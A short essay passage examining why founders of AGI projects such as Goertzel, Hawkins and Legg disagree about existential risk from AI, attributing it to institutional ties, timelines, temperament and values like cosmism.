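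Ties to the Singularity Institute seem to have influenced who joined the debate more than which side they took. Goertzel and Omohundro both held positions there, but Goertzel became its most persistent critic among the founders, while Omohundro supplied one of its best arguments. Hawkins had no comparable connection and used his own vocabulary, which may be why he and his opponents so often misunderstood each other. Goertzel might have written less about the Scary Idea if the institute's supporters had been less hostile to his project.

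Timelines explain more of the disagreement about risk among experts in general than among the founders. In Field's survey, academics were much more likely than safety researchers to say that AGI was too far away to worry about, with average ratings of 3.18 and 1.86. People rarely start a company to build something they think is centuries away. Legg, Goertzel and Hawkins all hoped for fairly quick progress, so they had reason to think about the consequences, but they still disagreed about the risk.

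Temperament is the hardest of these explanations to test, but Goertzel has offered some evidence. He told Luke Muehlhauser that reason was far weaker than intuition in both of them. If he was right about himself, his arguments may be an honest attempt to explain confidence he would have had anyway. The same could be true of a pessimist, so this is no reason to believe one side over the other.

The founders' values also affect how bad an outcome seems to them. Goertzel has advocated cosmism, which Fitzgerald and colleagues describe as the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos and not just humanity. Goertzel adds that ordinary humans should be free to decide whether to go on as they are. Hawkins and Schmidhuber also see value in a future in which machines carry on without us.

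Suppose two people share the same theory of intelligence and agree that there is a 10% chance that machines will replace humanity. One thinks this would destroy nearly everything of value, while the other thinks the machines might carry on much of what matters. The first has a far stronger reason to delay AGI.
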